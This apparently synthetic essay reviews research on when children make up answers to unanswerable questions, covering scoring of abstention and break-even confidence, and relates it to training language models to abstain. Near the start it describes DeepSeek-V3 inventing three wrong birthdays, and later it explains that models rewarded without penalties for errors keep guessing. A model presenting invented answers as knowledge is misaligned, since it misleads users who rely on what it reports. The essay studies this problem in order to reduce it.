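# What research on children answering unanswerable questions suggests about training language models to abstain

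## What counts as an unanswerable question, and how is "I don't know" scored?

Abstention means declining to answer a question because one does not know the answer, usually by saying "I don't know". Young children often answer when they ought to abstain, and since about 1980 psychologists have run experiments on when children make up answers and what leads them to admit ignorance. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce confident but invented answers, and researchers try to change this through training. The two problems look alike, so the experiments with children may hold lessons for training models. They may also mislead, because children and language models arrive at answers in very different ways.

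Waterman (2024), in *From the archive*, looks back on experiments from more than twenty years earlier that asked children questions such as whether a jumper (a sweater) is angrier than a tree. The consensus was that jumpers are angrier. A language model did something similar when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

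### Four kinds of question

Nobody could find out how angry a jumper is, but Kalai's family could tell us his birthday. These two kinds of question call for different replies, and a count of "I don't know" answers means little unless we know which kind was asked.

Nonsensical questions have no meaningful answer. Moston (2008), in *Is a Grey heavier than a Green?*, recounts that Hughes and Grieve asked children aged five to nine "Is milk bigger than water?" and "Is red heavier than yellow?". The children answered without much difficulty and gave reasons. The fitting reply is that the question makes no sense. "I don't know" is slightly wrong because it suggests that somebody better informed might know. Brown, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Developmental Differences in Children’s Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, point out that children who answer may recognise that the question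 is nonsense but want to please the adult.

Hughes and Grieve also told the children about two flies crawling up a wall and asked which one got to the top first. This seems to be a different sort of question from the others, though Moston groups them all as essentially meaningless. Flies do climb walls, and one of the two may well have got there first, but the questioner never said which. An unanswerable question is one like this, which makes sense but whose answer the respondent was never given and cannot work out. Experimenters create such questions by telling a story or showing a film and then asking about details it left out. In *Interviewing children and adults*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) told two short stories to 128 children and 23 adults, and the stories answered only half of the questions that followed.

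An unanswerable question has two good replies, which are "I don't know" and a rejection of the question, such as "the story didn't say". Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, prefer rejection when the respondent knows enough to give it. They showed adults a video of a burglary and asked, among other things, where the robbers said they were going afterwards, which the video never mentions. Police would learn more from a witness who replied "they didn't say" than from one who replied "I don't know", which leaves open whether the robbers said it and the witness missed it. Adults nonetheless choose "I don't know" more often than rejection, perhaps because repeatedly saying "that was not there" feels unhelpful.

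A misleading question suggests or presupposes something false. Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing* describes an experiment in which researchers asked three- to five-year-olds whether a woman had worn a baseball hat or a flowered hat, when she had worn a straw one. A child who remembers the straw hat should correct the question, because answering "I don't know" would leave out what the child knows.

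The line between unanswerable and misleading questions is not sharp. For example, the question about the robbers' destination falsely presupposes that they named one. Researchers also draw the line in different places. Scoboria and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mulder and Vrij as evidence on unanswerable questions, while Koriat, Goldsmith and colleagues (2001), in *The Credibility of Children's Testimony*, describe that experiment's questions as misleading. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without reading the questions.

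The last category is answerable questions whose answer the respondent has forgotten or never learned. Koriat and colleagues showed schoolchildren pictures of a family getting ready for a picnic and later asked about the colour of the mother's dress. The pictures showed the dress, but one child may never have noticed its colour, another may have forgotten it, and a third may half remember that it was blue. Whether the third child should say "blue" or "I don't know" depends on how sure the child is and on the consequences of a mistake.

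The question about Kalai's birthday is hard to place in this scheme. An experimenter who wrote a story knows which answers it contains, but few chatbot users know whether the model's training text contained the answer to their question. An outsider therefore usually cannot tell whether the answer was missing from the training text or the model failed to retain it.

Before questioning a child, professional interviewers give instructions, called ground rules, that roughly follow these distinctions. According to Department of Justice Canada, the most common are to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, to say when a question doesn't make sense, and to correct the interviewer's mistakes.

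### Guesses as evidence

In a forensic interview, a police officer or social worker questions a child to gather evidence, often about suspected abuse. Koriat and colleagues note that in child molestation cases the child's account may be the main or only evidence. According to Brown and colleagues, social workers and police officers use the account to make decisions about the child's welfare, and lawyers, judges and jurors later use it to make decisions about someone else. None of these people can tell from a transcript that a particular "yes" was a guess.

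Interviewers cannot avoid asking unanswerable questions because, as Scoboria and colleagues observe, they did not witness the event and so do not know which of their questions have answers. The more questions they ask, and the more specific the questions, the more unanswerable ones they will ask by accident.

A child's guess can also carry over into later interviews. *Children's uncertain responses when testifying about alleged sexual abuse in Scottish courts* (2018) cites two experiments in which researchers made adults and children guess at misleading questions. Both groups tended to assert the wrong information in later interviews. An interviewer's expectations can also distort what children report. Department of Justice Canada describes a 1997 experiment in which five- and six-year-olds watched a "janitor" handle some dolls. Some interviewers then suggested that he had been cleaning the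 dolls, others suggested that he had behaved improperly with them, and a third group stayed neutral. The children's accounts came to match what the biased interviewer suggested, and switched when an interviewer with the opposite bias followed.

Saying "I don't know" also has a drawback, because a child who says it about something she saw withholds evidence. Koriat and colleagues explain the conflict with the witness's oath, which demands both "the whole truth" and "nothing but the truth." The first is measured by how much the witness reports and the second by how much of the report is right.

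### Quantity, accuracy and over-abstention

Quantity is the share of all answerable questions that the respondent answers correctly. Accuracy is the share of the answers given that are correct. Koriat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a witness who is asked 15 questions and remembers the answers to 10. If she answers everything and gets the other five wrong, her quantity and accuracy are both 10/15, or 67%. If she answers only the 10 she remembers and says "I don't remember" to the rest, her quantity is still 67%, but her accuracy is 10/10, or 100%.

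The two measures can differ only under free report, where the respondent may skip a question or say "I don't know". Under forced report, the respondent must answer every question, so the number of answers equals the number of questions and the two percentages are the same. A test that doesn't allow abstention therefore cannot show whether a respondent would have known when to abstain.

A respondent could reach perfect accuracy but be of little use by answering only the easiest of fifteen questions and declining the rest. Over-abstention means saying "I don't know" to questions one could have answered correctly, which reduces the quantity of correct answers. Researchers can measure it directly by going back to the skipped questions and asking for an answer to each, as Koriat and colleagues did with their free-report group.

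Unanswerable questions need to be scored separately because they have no correct detail to report. Scoboria and colleagues count a rejection as correct, an invented detail as an error and "I don't know" as no answer, which leaves it out of the accuracy calculation. If a witness hears ten unanswerable questions, rejects three, invents answers to three and says "I don't know" to four, her accuracy is 3/6, or 50%. A second witness who invents three answers and says "I don't know" to the other seven has an accuracy of 0/3, or zero, although he invented no more than she did. The share of all unanswerable questions that receive invented answers is therefore often more informative than accuracy.

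### Break-even confidence

Whether a doubtful answer is worth giving depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the respondent's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p − λ + λp.

Abstaining earns exactly 0, so answering pays better when p + λp > λ, that is, when

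**p > λ / (1 + λ).**

The quantity on the right is the break-even confidence. With λ = 0, it is 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a random guess at a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. With λ = 1, it is 1/2, so answering has the higher expected score when the answer is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 3, it is 3/4.

Koriat and colleagues used λ = 1 with children in a game for prizes, and even the seven- to nine-year-olds gave more accurate reports when they could skip questions. Some of the questions offered five options. A blind guess at one of those is right a fifth of the time and loses 0.6 points on average, so a child with no idea scores better by skipping. A blind guess at a yes/no question is right half the time, so at λ = 1 it earns 0 on average, the same as abstaining. The penalty has to exceed 1 for blind guesses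 at yes/no questions to lose points on average.

Kalai and colleagues use the same rule from the other end. They choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), which gives 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, apparently a slip, as their formula gives 3.)

The example of the witness with 15 questions shows how the penalty changes the value of different habits. The first two rows come from Koriat and colleagues, and the other two are variations on their case.

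| What the witness does | Quantity | Accuracy | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 15, gets 10 right | 67% | 67% | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Answers only the 10 she remembers | 67% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Answers only 6 of those 10 | 40% | 100% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Skips 5 questions at random (on average) | 44% | 67% | 6.7 | 3.3 | −3.3 |

At λ = 0, the first two habits tie only because all five of her guesses happened to be wrong. One correct guess would have put answering everything ahead. At λ = 3, even heavy over-abstention scores higher than answering everything.

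Abstaining helps only when a respondent skips the questions she is more likely to get wrong. The witness who skips at random abstains as often as the one who answers only what she remembers, but she is no more accurate than if she had answered every question. Psychologists therefore separate monitoring, which is judging how likely one's answer is to be right, from control, which is deciding whether to give it. The break-even formula is a rule for control. It takes p as given, so a respondent who estimates p poorly can follow the rule and still score badly.

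The formula also does not specify a value for λ. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a wrong answer would do, but that this harm varies too much between problems, applications and users for such a penalty to be practical. They propose stating the threshold in the instructions, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program with many adjustable numbers, about 600 billion in DeepSeek-V3. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible continuation and writes by picking from the probable ones. Its training has two stages.

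In pretraining, developers run an enormous collection of text through the model and gradually adjust its parameters so that it assigns high probability to what the text contains. This makes the model good at producing plausible continuations. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", it will tend to produce something that looks like a date, whether or not the collection contained his actual birth date.

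Post-training then turns this model into a system that answers questions. One method is fine-tuning, where developers train the model further on questions paired with the replies they want. To teach abstention, they can pair questions the model gets wrong with the reply "I don't know". Another method is reinforcement learning (RL), which doesn't require example replies. The model produces answers, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

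A three-way reward scores correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers differently, for example with 1, 0 and −λ points. Under that scheme, abstaining earns more on average than any answer whose chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ). Training should therefore favour "I don't know" on questions where every answer falls below that threshold, provided that something in the model's computation distinguishes them from the rest. With λ = 0, abstaining never earns more than guessing, which is a large part of how Kalai and colleagues explain why models keep guessing.

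The children in the prize game heard the scoring rule before they began, so they could apply it from the first question. RL can train a model without giving it the rule, because the rewards change its behaviour over many rounds. Kalai and colleagues propose writing a threshold into the question, which would bring the model's situation closer to the children's.

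## Which questions lead children to make up answers?

When children have no scoring rule, whether they abstain depends heavily on how the adult words the question. This was not clear from the earliest experiments, which seemed to show that children will answer almost anything. According to *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001), Hughes and Grieve's 1980 study, which used questions about milk and water, suggested that children neither ask for clarification nor show uncertainty when a question is nonsense. Pratt published similar findings in 1990, and *Children's requests for clarification in investigative interviews about suspected sexual abuse* (2016) cites both papers as evidence that children reply to bizarre questions and rarely ask what the adult means.

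But the question about milk and water is a yes-or-no question, so a child who says "yes" may simply have picked one of the two possible answers.

### Yes/no questions and wh- questions

To find out how much the format of a question matters, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, asked five- to eight-year-olds a mixture of sensible and nonsensical questions. Half of each kind were yes-or-no questions, and half were open questions, such as "What do feet have for breakfast?", mostly comparable to the wh- questions of later experiments. The children answered all the sensible questions appropriately. They tried to answer three-quarters of the nonsensical yes-or-no questions but only a small proportion of the nonsensical open ones. Waterman recalls that children were much more likely to call the question about feet silly or say that they didn't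 understand it.

The first experiment was flawed because all the nonsensical closed questions compared two things, as the one about the jumper and the tree does, and children might try to answer comparisons whatever their format. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which half the questions of each format were comparisons. Children tried to answer the nonsensical closed questions whether or not they included a comparison, and few tried to answer the nonsensical open ones.

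Three weeks after the first experiment, the researchers asked the same children which of the questions were sensible and which were silly. *Children's uncertain responses when testifying about alleged sexual abuse in Scottish courts* reports that 92–96% of those who had answered nonsensical questions knew that the questions were silly. Most of them evidently didn't believe that jumpers have tempers, but they may not have been thinking "this is silly" when they said "yes". The later task offered "silly" as one of two replies, while the original question had offered only "yes" and "no". Both times, the children may have been picking from the replies the adult gave them.

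Brown and colleagues suggested that children answer nonsense questions out of a wish to please the adult. This cannot be the whole explanation, because adults also asked the open questions, and the children declined to answer most of those. To explain the difference, the wish would have to be stronger for yes/no questions, which is possible, since children learn very early that such questions call for a reply.

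Interviewers rarely ask nonsensical questions, such as ones about angry jumpers, so unanswerable questions are a more useful test. In a 2001 experiment, Waterman and colleagues asked children and adults about two short stories. Half of the answerable questions and half of the unanswerable ones were closed (yes-or-no) questions, and the rest were wh- questions. Both children and adults got almost all the answerable questions right, and most of them said they didn't know the answer to unanswerable wh- questions. But when an unanswerable question was closed, most of the children and just over one-fifth of the adults answered yes or no.

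The children's high scores on the answerable questions show that they had understood and remembered the stories, so poor memory probably doesn't explain their invented answers. They also don't seem to have been unwilling to admit ignorance in general, because they admitted it readily when the question began with "what" or "who".

Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2004), in *Indicating when you do not know the answer*, found the same pattern when they questioned 149 children aged five to nine about a live event staged in front of them. The children again did well on answerable questions and were more likely to say "I don't know" to unanswerable wh- questions than to unanswerable yes/no questions. They also said it more often when the interviewer had missed the event. Eight-year-olds responded correctly more often than six-year-olds.

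Preschool children abstain even less. Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013), in *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, tested 120 children aged two to five and 30 adults. An experimenter performed a simple action, such as rolling a ball, then asked "Did I roll the ball?", "Did I bounce the ball?" and, using a made-up verb, "Did I twireno the ball?" The experimenter told everyone three times that they could say "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

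Only 1.6% of the children's replies were "I don't know", but two-thirds of the questions had a correct answer. Even if every "I don't know" had been a reply to one of the other questions, which used made-up verbs, the children would have abstained on fewer than 5% of those. The adults abstained on 43% of the questions with made-up verbs, which was less than the researchers had expected, and on none of the others. None of the two-year-olds ever said "I don't know", while a third of the five-year-olds did at least once.

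The answers children gave instead also changed with age. Two-year-olds leaned towards "yes" whatever the question. Children from three to five showed no leaning when they could understand the question, but leaned towards "no" when the verb was made up, as did the adults. This "no" is a reasonable guess, because a child who saw the ball roll already has a word for what happened and may suppose that "twireno" means something else. But an interviewer would hear the same "no" from a child who had understood the question and was reporting what she saw.

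Interviewers often ask young children yes/no questions. Fritzley and colleagues cite a 1994 review by McGough and Warren, who found that these made up 64% of the questions child protection workers asked young children.

### When an answer comes easily to mind

Children might guess at yes/no questions because they feel they must say one or the other, or because guessing is easy when the question supplies the possible answers. Questions about colour and number help to separate these explanations. "What colour was the car?" is a wh- question and doesn't supply possible answers, but a four-year-old can easily think of a colour.

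*Don't Know Responding in Young Maltreated Children*, by McWilliams, Williams and colleagues, reports two studies with a total of 301 maltreated children aged four to seven. The children watched videos and answered wh- questions, some about details in the videos and some about details that weren't there. In both studies, children guessed more often when asked about colour and number than when asked other wh- questions.

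In the first study, children gave more wrong answers when asked for the colour or number of something absent from the video, because fewer of them pointed out that it wasn't there. When the video did contain the detail, children said "I don't know" less often to colour and number questions but made no more errors, because more of their answers were correct. Some of their apparent readiness to guess was therefore knowledge. In the second study, the researchers matched the content of the two kinds of question more closely. Children were then less likely to say "I don't know" when asked for the colour or number of something absent, and those who had received no instruction about saying it gave more wrong answers.

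McWilliams and colleagues attribute this to how easily a child can come up with a response. Even the youngest children admit that they don't know when no response is available, but if they can produce one, they claim to know, even when it is pure speculation. This would account for children's answers to both the colour questions and the yes/no questions. McWilliams and colleagues also mention that yes/no questions test recognition, which is easier than recall, so children often have less reason to say "I don't know". This makes sense for answerable questions, but it cannot explain the guesses in the 2001 experiment, where the stories contained nothing for the children to recognise.

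The question about what feet eat for breakfast is a problem for this explanation. Most five-year-olds can name a breakfast food, and "toast" should come to mind about as easily as a colour, yet few children answered nonsensical open questions. Perhaps choosing a breakfast for feet makes a child imagine feet eating and notice the absurdity, while saying "yes" requires no imagining. Ease of answering probably matters most when nothing else about the question seems strange.

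McWilliams and colleagues point out that "What did he do?" presupposes that he did something, but a child who saw him do nothing can truthfully say "nothing". They suggest that having this easy answer may reduce guessing, and they advise interviewers to learn about colours and numbers through broader requests, such as "Tell me everything you saw".

Whether children make up answers depends on the child as well as the question. Waterman and Blades (2013), in *The effect of delay and individual differences on children's tendency to guess*, staged an event in the classrooms of five- to eight-year-olds and interviewed the children the next day or five months later. They asked both answerable and unanswerable questions, and measured the children's verbal ability and self-perceptions. Delay, verbal ability and self-perceptions all affected whether children correctly said that they didn't know.

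A delay matters even for unanswerable questions because children whose memory of an event has faded can't easily tell whether a detail was missing or they have forgotten it. While the memory is fresh, they can notice that the event didn't include the detail. The effect of self-perceptions suggests that whether children admit ignorance also depends partly on how they see themselves.

Children don't necessarily say "I don't know" more often as their memory fades. Fritzley and colleagues repeated their experiment with 80 other children and asked them the same questions again a week later. By then the children were worse at re-enacting the actions, so they had forgotten some of what they saw. Yet 7 said "I don't know" in the second interview, compared with 12 in the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Instead, the children said "no" more often.

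### How old is the captain?

Schoolchildren can use arithmetic to produce an answer to almost any question that contains two numbers. In *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* (1980), the primary-school team at IREM de Grenoble, a French group that researches mathematics teaching, told 97 pupils aged about seven to nine that a boat was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. The problem didn't give the captain's age, but 76 of the pupils worked one out from the numbers of animals.

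The team had expected pupils to check whether the information fitted the question, so they gave six similar problems to more classes and added "What do you think of this problem?" after each one. The table shows how many pupils responded in each way.

| Response | Aged about 7–9 | Aged about 9–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an age and expressed no doubt | 127 | 23 |
| Gave an age but expressed doubt | 16 | 13 |
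| Said that they couldn't answer | 20 | 74 |
| Estimated an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 |
| Left the page blank | 8 | 3 |
| All pupils | 171 | 118 |

About 84% of the younger pupils and 31% of the older ones calculated an age, some of them despite having doubts. One pupil, whose problem had 10 of 36 sheep falling into the water, decided that the captain was 26 and then remarked that there seemed to be no connection between sheep and a captain.

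Pupils sometimes checked whether their answers were plausible. One pupil, aged nine or ten, was asked the age of a shepherd who had 125 sheep and 5 dogs. The pupil added to get 130 and subtracted to get 120, but thought both were rather large. The pupil then divided to get 25, which seemed all right. It was sensible to check the results, but the pupil did so only after calculating, so the check couldn't show that no calculation would work, and it made the invented answer more believable.

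One class of 28 pupils tried two of the problems, one after the other. Nine said that they couldn't find the captain's age, or didn't know how to, but then calculated that a teacher with 7 rows of 4 tables in her classroom was 28 years old. A boy called Peter said the second problem was less stupid than the first. Teachers and classroom tables go together, and 28 is a believable age for a teacher, so pupils had less reason to reject the second problem.

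Unsolvable problems are even harder to recognise when they look entirely ordinary. Jiménez and Verschaffel (2014), in *Development of Children’s Solutions of Non-Standard Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, interviewed 300 Spanish pupils individually, 50 from each of the six primary grades. In one problem, Maria has 13 euros, her friend Ana gives her 7 more for a circus ticket, and the pupil must say how much money Ana has now. Only 18.3% recognised that they couldn't tell. The share rose from 2% in the first grade to 34% in the sixth, well below the 63% of older Grenoble pupils who said they couldn't answer. The comparison is rough because the two experiments were decades apart and in different countries.

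Jiménez and Verschaffel marked an answer as correct only if the pupil explained that information was missing. A plain "I don't know" therefore counted as an error, but only 2.1% of errors came from pupils who gave no answer. In most of the rest, pupils added the two numbers or did some other calculation with them. In about one error in six, the pupil noticed that information was missing and made up a number to replace it. For example, one pupil reasoned that Ana had started with 7 euros and given away all 7, so she had none left.

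Schooling may encourage children to make up answers. Jiménez and Verschaffel cite a 1983 study by Radatz in which the share of children who tried to solve captain-type problems rose from 10% in kindergarten to 60% in the fourth grade. Being too young to know better would not explain that rise. Jiménez and Verschaffel argue that pupils gradually learn to expect every word problem to have a solution, and their textbooks give them little reason to doubt it. Only 3.1%, 1.6% and 0.6% of the addition problems from three major Spanish publishers had missing or superfluous information, so a pupil who always calculates will rarely go wrong for that reason.

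Teachers may reinforce the habit. Jiménez and Verschaffel describe an experiment in which trainee teachers marked pupils' answers to problems that didn't fit real life, and gave considerably better marks to routine calculations than to answers that took reality into account. Some pupils who recognise an unsolvable problem think the failing is their own. In the 1980s, Puchalska and Semadeni gave such a problem to children aged 7 to 12. Many concluded that it had no solution, but most of those children believed that a better student or the teacher could solve it.

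If pupils calculate because they are in a mathematics lesson, they should do it less elsewhere. Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss (2018), in *I added the numbers, it's math!*, tested this with 48 pupils at a bilingual school in Berlin, half in a mathematics class and half in a language class. The mathematics class gave arithmetic answers to an average of 2.87 of the five captain-type problems, and the language class to 2.33. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with only one class in each condition, it might have come from differences between the classes rather than from the subject being taught.

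The pupils' own explanations are more informative. One in the mathematics class said that she had written a number because it was a maths test "and we have to answer every question". The researcher had indeed told both classes to leave nothing blank. That instruction was close to forced report and may have raised the number of calculations in both classes. Some pupils in the language class got around it by crossing out the question or writing a question mark. One wrote the question mark next to a calculated answer that the pupil knew was wrong.

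### Remembering an invented answer

Inventing a detail about a real event may be riskier than answering a nonsensical arithmetic problem, because a witness can later confuse the invention with the memory. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes how Ackil and Zaragoza tested this in 1998. They showed children and adults a film clip and then asked questions about it, including some about things that weren't in the clip, such as what somebody had stolen when there had been no theft. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when they were sure. A week later, the researchers asked everyone which details they had talked about and which they had seen.

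Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2014) reported in *The Development of Differential Mnemonic Effects of False Denials and Forced Confabulations* that both children and adults came to remember seeing things they had made up under pressure, and that younger children were more prone to this than older children and adults. In a similar experiment to the one above, 170 people (children aged 6 to 8, children aged 10 to 12, and adults) watched a video of a tradesman stealing from an empty house. The researchers then asked them five questions about real details and three about invented ones, such as which pet was in the living room. A week later, a different experimenter warned everybody that some of the earlier questions had been mistaken, and then asked whether they had seen a pet.

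In the youngest group, children who had to answer remembered an average of 1.67 of the three invented details, compared with 0.75 among those who could decline. Both groups had heard the same questions, so hearing a pet mentioned cannot explain the difference. Having to name one apparently made the false memory more likely, and the warning didn't remove the effect. The test used yes/no questions, which young children are bad at declining, but this applied to both groups. It asked only whether they had seen a pet, so a "yes" from a child who had invented a dog doesn't show that the child remembered that dog.

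The older children and adults in this experiment showed no reliable increase in false memories. But in the two experiments of *Interviewing Witnesses*, interviewers made adults invent details about a video in face-to-face interviews, and within a week some of the adults had false memories of things they had knowingly made up. The interviewers responded to some invented answers with a neutral "O.K." and confirmed others as correct. False memories were more common for the confirmed answers.

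## Do children know that they do not know?

A child who names the colour of a car that the film never showed may sense that she doesn't know but think the adult expects an answer. Or she may not notice her ignorance, because a colour came to mind and felt like knowledge. Her answer would be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Assuring her that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer may help if she already has doubts, but if she has none, she will see no reason to say it.

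### How a memory becomes an answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, set out a model that separates these two possibilities. A person who is asked a question searches her memory for the best candidate answer, which may be a wild guess. She then judges how likely this answer is to be right. Finally, she compares that probability with a criterion, the lowest probability at which she is willing to answer, and withholds the answer if it falls short.

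A child's criterion depends on the situation. It is her own version of the break-even confidence, and the two can differ because nobody tells a witness the value of λ. A child who feels obliged to answer has a very low criterion. One who doesn't notice her ignorance may have a sensible criterion but still guess, because she thinks her guess is probably right.

Koriat and Goldsmith simulated an imaginary person to show how much depends on monitoring. Half of her candidate answers are right, and she spreads them evenly over eleven levels of probability from 0 to 1. If she monitors well, 70% of the answers she rates at 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. If she cannot monitor at all, half are right at every level. The percentages below follow from these assumptions.

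| Criterion | Accuracy, good monitoring | Quantity, good monitoring | Accuracy, no monitoring | Quantity, no monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answers everything) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 41% | 50% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 25% | 50% | 14% |

Good monitoring lets a witness gain accuracy by giving up quantity, and she gives up more for each point of accuracy as she becomes stricter. The first 25-point gain in accuracy lowers quantity by 9 points, and the next 15-point gain lowers it by 16. Without monitoring, a stricter criterion amounts to skipping questions at random. Poor memory harms accuracy less than poor monitoring does. A witness who remembers very little but can tell her memories from her guesses could report the few details she remembers without error.

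### An adult who expects an answer

Children have good reason to think that adults want answers. Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson (2015) point out in *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children* that adults often ask children questions to which they already know the answer, such as where the child went that morning or what kind of animal this is. A child used to such questions may feel that saying "I don't know" is a failure.

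The break-even formula can include this feeling. Suppose that saying "I don't know" costs the child c points of the adult's approval, while a right answer still earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ. Answering now pays better when p − λ(1 − p) > −c, which gives

**p > (λ − c) / (1 + λ).**

With λ = 1 and c = 0.5, the break-even confidence falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A blind guess at a yes/no question is right about half the time, which is well above 1/4, but a blind guess at a stranger's name is almost never right. A child who knows she is guessing might therefore answer unanswerable yes/no questions but decline wh- questions, even if she is equally keen to please in both cases. The formula doesn't explain answers to nonsensical questions, because those questions have no right answer.

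In the 2004 experiment by Waterman and colleagues, children admitted ignorance more often to an interviewer who had missed the staged event, although her absence shouldn't have affected how well they remembered it. This suggests that they were willing to answer with less confidence when the interviewer already knew what had happened, perhaps because her questions felt like a test.

But an interviewer's knowledge could also affect monitoring. If an interviewer who saw the event asks what colour the bag was, a child may reasonably infer that there was a bag and that they have forgotten it. The same question from an interviewer who wasn't there is weaker evidence of a bag. Both effects would make children guess more when the interviewer had been present, and the experiment can't separate them.

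Brubacher and colleagues report that telling children that the interviewer hadn't been there also had some effect. In Mulder and Vrij's 1996 experiment, it reduced wrong answers to misleading questions among both four- to five-year-olds and eight- to ten-year-olds. In Waterman and Blades (2011), *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, it helped the six-year-olds but not the eight-year-olds.

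If children guess because they fear an adult's disapproval, a friendlier interviewer should get fewer invented answers. But friendliness could also have the opposite effect by making children more eager to please. *Effects of Interviewer Support on Children's Memory and Suggestibility*, by Saywitz, Wells and colleagues, reviewed 15 articles, 13 on experiments and 2 on real interviews, and pooled the results of eight experiments that reported enough data. The supportive interviewers typically smiled, made eye contact and used the child's name, while many of the others were formal and distant.

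Children made fewer errors with supportive interviewers, by 0.32 standard deviations on suggestive questions and 0.18 on other questions. Friendliness therefore didn't make children more compliant, at least when interviewers took care not to reward particular answers. It may have made them less afraid to contradict an adult. Part of the difference may also have arisen because the interviewers used for comparison were unusually cold.

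Children said "I don't know" too rarely for Saywitz and colleagues to pool those replies, so their analysis provides little evidence about abstention. On suggestive questions, correct answers rose by 0.29 standard deviations, about as much as errors fell. Most of that improvement probably came from children rejecting the suggestion rather than admitting ignorance.

### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

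Pressure to answer can explain a guess only if the child knows that she is guessing. *Escape From Metaignorance* (Rohwer, Kloo and Perner, 2012) tested whether children know this by asking 92 children aged three to seven about a toy in a closed box. In one condition, the children had seen no toys beforehand. In another, they had seen and named two toys before the experimenter, hidden by a screen, put one of them in the box.

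Each time, the experimenter asked, "Do you know now which toy is inside or do you not know?" Children who claimed to know had to name the toy and then say whether they really knew or were just guessing. The table shows how often children admitted ignorance, either at first or when asked whether they were guessing.

| Age | Had seen no toys | Had seen two toys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 22% |
| 4 | 84% | 31% |
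| 5 | 80% | 35% |
| 6 | 95% | 93% |
| 7 | 100% | 95% |

After seeing two toys, the children under six maintained a false claim of knowledge about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for the six- and seven-year-olds. Brubacher and colleagues describe these figures as rates of guessing, but the older children guessed much more often than that. Of the 40 older children, 23 claimed at least once to know which toy was in the box, and 21 of those 23 admitted they were guessing when the experimenter asked. Only 5 of the 45 younger children who had made the same claim admitted to guessing.

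The younger children were generally willing to admit ignorance, because they did so readily when they had seen nothing. They knew that the box contained a toy, so they could have said "a ball" or "a car" if they had only wanted to give the adult an answer. They also probably understood the follow-up question, since Rohwer and colleagues cite evidence that four-year-olds associate "know" with greater certainty than "guess".

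Rohwer and colleagues tested whether children claimed to know because they thought a one-in-two chance of being right was good enough. They showed another 101 children two, three, five or ten toys before hiding one. With ten toys, a guess is right only a tenth of the time, so a child who weighed her chances should have been more cautious. The number of toys made no significant difference to how often children of any age claimed to know.

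Rohwer and colleagues conclude that young children rely on a feeling of competence. If a plausible answer comes to mind easily, children take this as a sign that they know, without checking whether they ever saw or heard the fact. McWilliams and colleagues give a similar explanation for guesses about colour and number. Rohwer's account also explains why the number of toys didn't matter, since only one toy has to come to mind.

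Children seem to judge other people's certainty better than their own. Rohwer and colleagues cite experiments by Pillow in which an adult hid one of two balls and five-year-olds didn't see which. When the children stated the ball's colour, they rated their own certainty at 77% on average. In a similar task, five-year-olds rated another person's certainty at only 49%. They apparently understood that somebody who hadn't seen the hiding couldn't be sure, but didn't apply this to themselves.

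A nonverbal version gave a similar result. In pilot studies with 57 children aged three to eight, Rohwer and colleagues hid either a toy cat or a toy dog in an animal house. The children could put in a fish for the cat, a bone for the dog, or both to make sure the animal had something to eat. They won a star for choosing both and lost a star for choosing only one, yet children below school age still tended to act as if they knew which animal was inside.

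### When somebody needs the answer

Young children may sense that they don't know something but not say so when an experimenter quizzes them. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) asked 36 three- and four-year-olds whether they would tell a man called Max which toy was in a box or leave it to the experimenter to tell him. The children agreed to tell Max on 63% of trials when they knew which toy it was, 47% when it could be either of two, and 33% when they had seen no toys. When the experimenter later asked them directly whether they knew, the same children overstated their knowledge in the two-toy case.

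The children seem to have been more careful about informing Max than about describing their own knowledge. However, the researchers counted declining as correct whenever the child didn't know the answer, and children also declined on 37% of the trials where they did know, perhaps because some were shy. The fall in the rate of informing Max, from 63% to 47%, is therefore only modest evidence that they sensed their ignorance when there were two toys.

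Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, found a much larger effect. An experimenter hid one of three toy animals and left the room. The child's partner, another adult, could win a sticker by naming the animal but had to rely on the child's advice. The child could look through a window that was either clear or too blurry to show which animal it was. When the partner asked directly, three-year-olds admitted ignorance on 81% of trials with the blurry window and only 2% with the clear one. Five-year-olds did so on 61% and 6% of trials.

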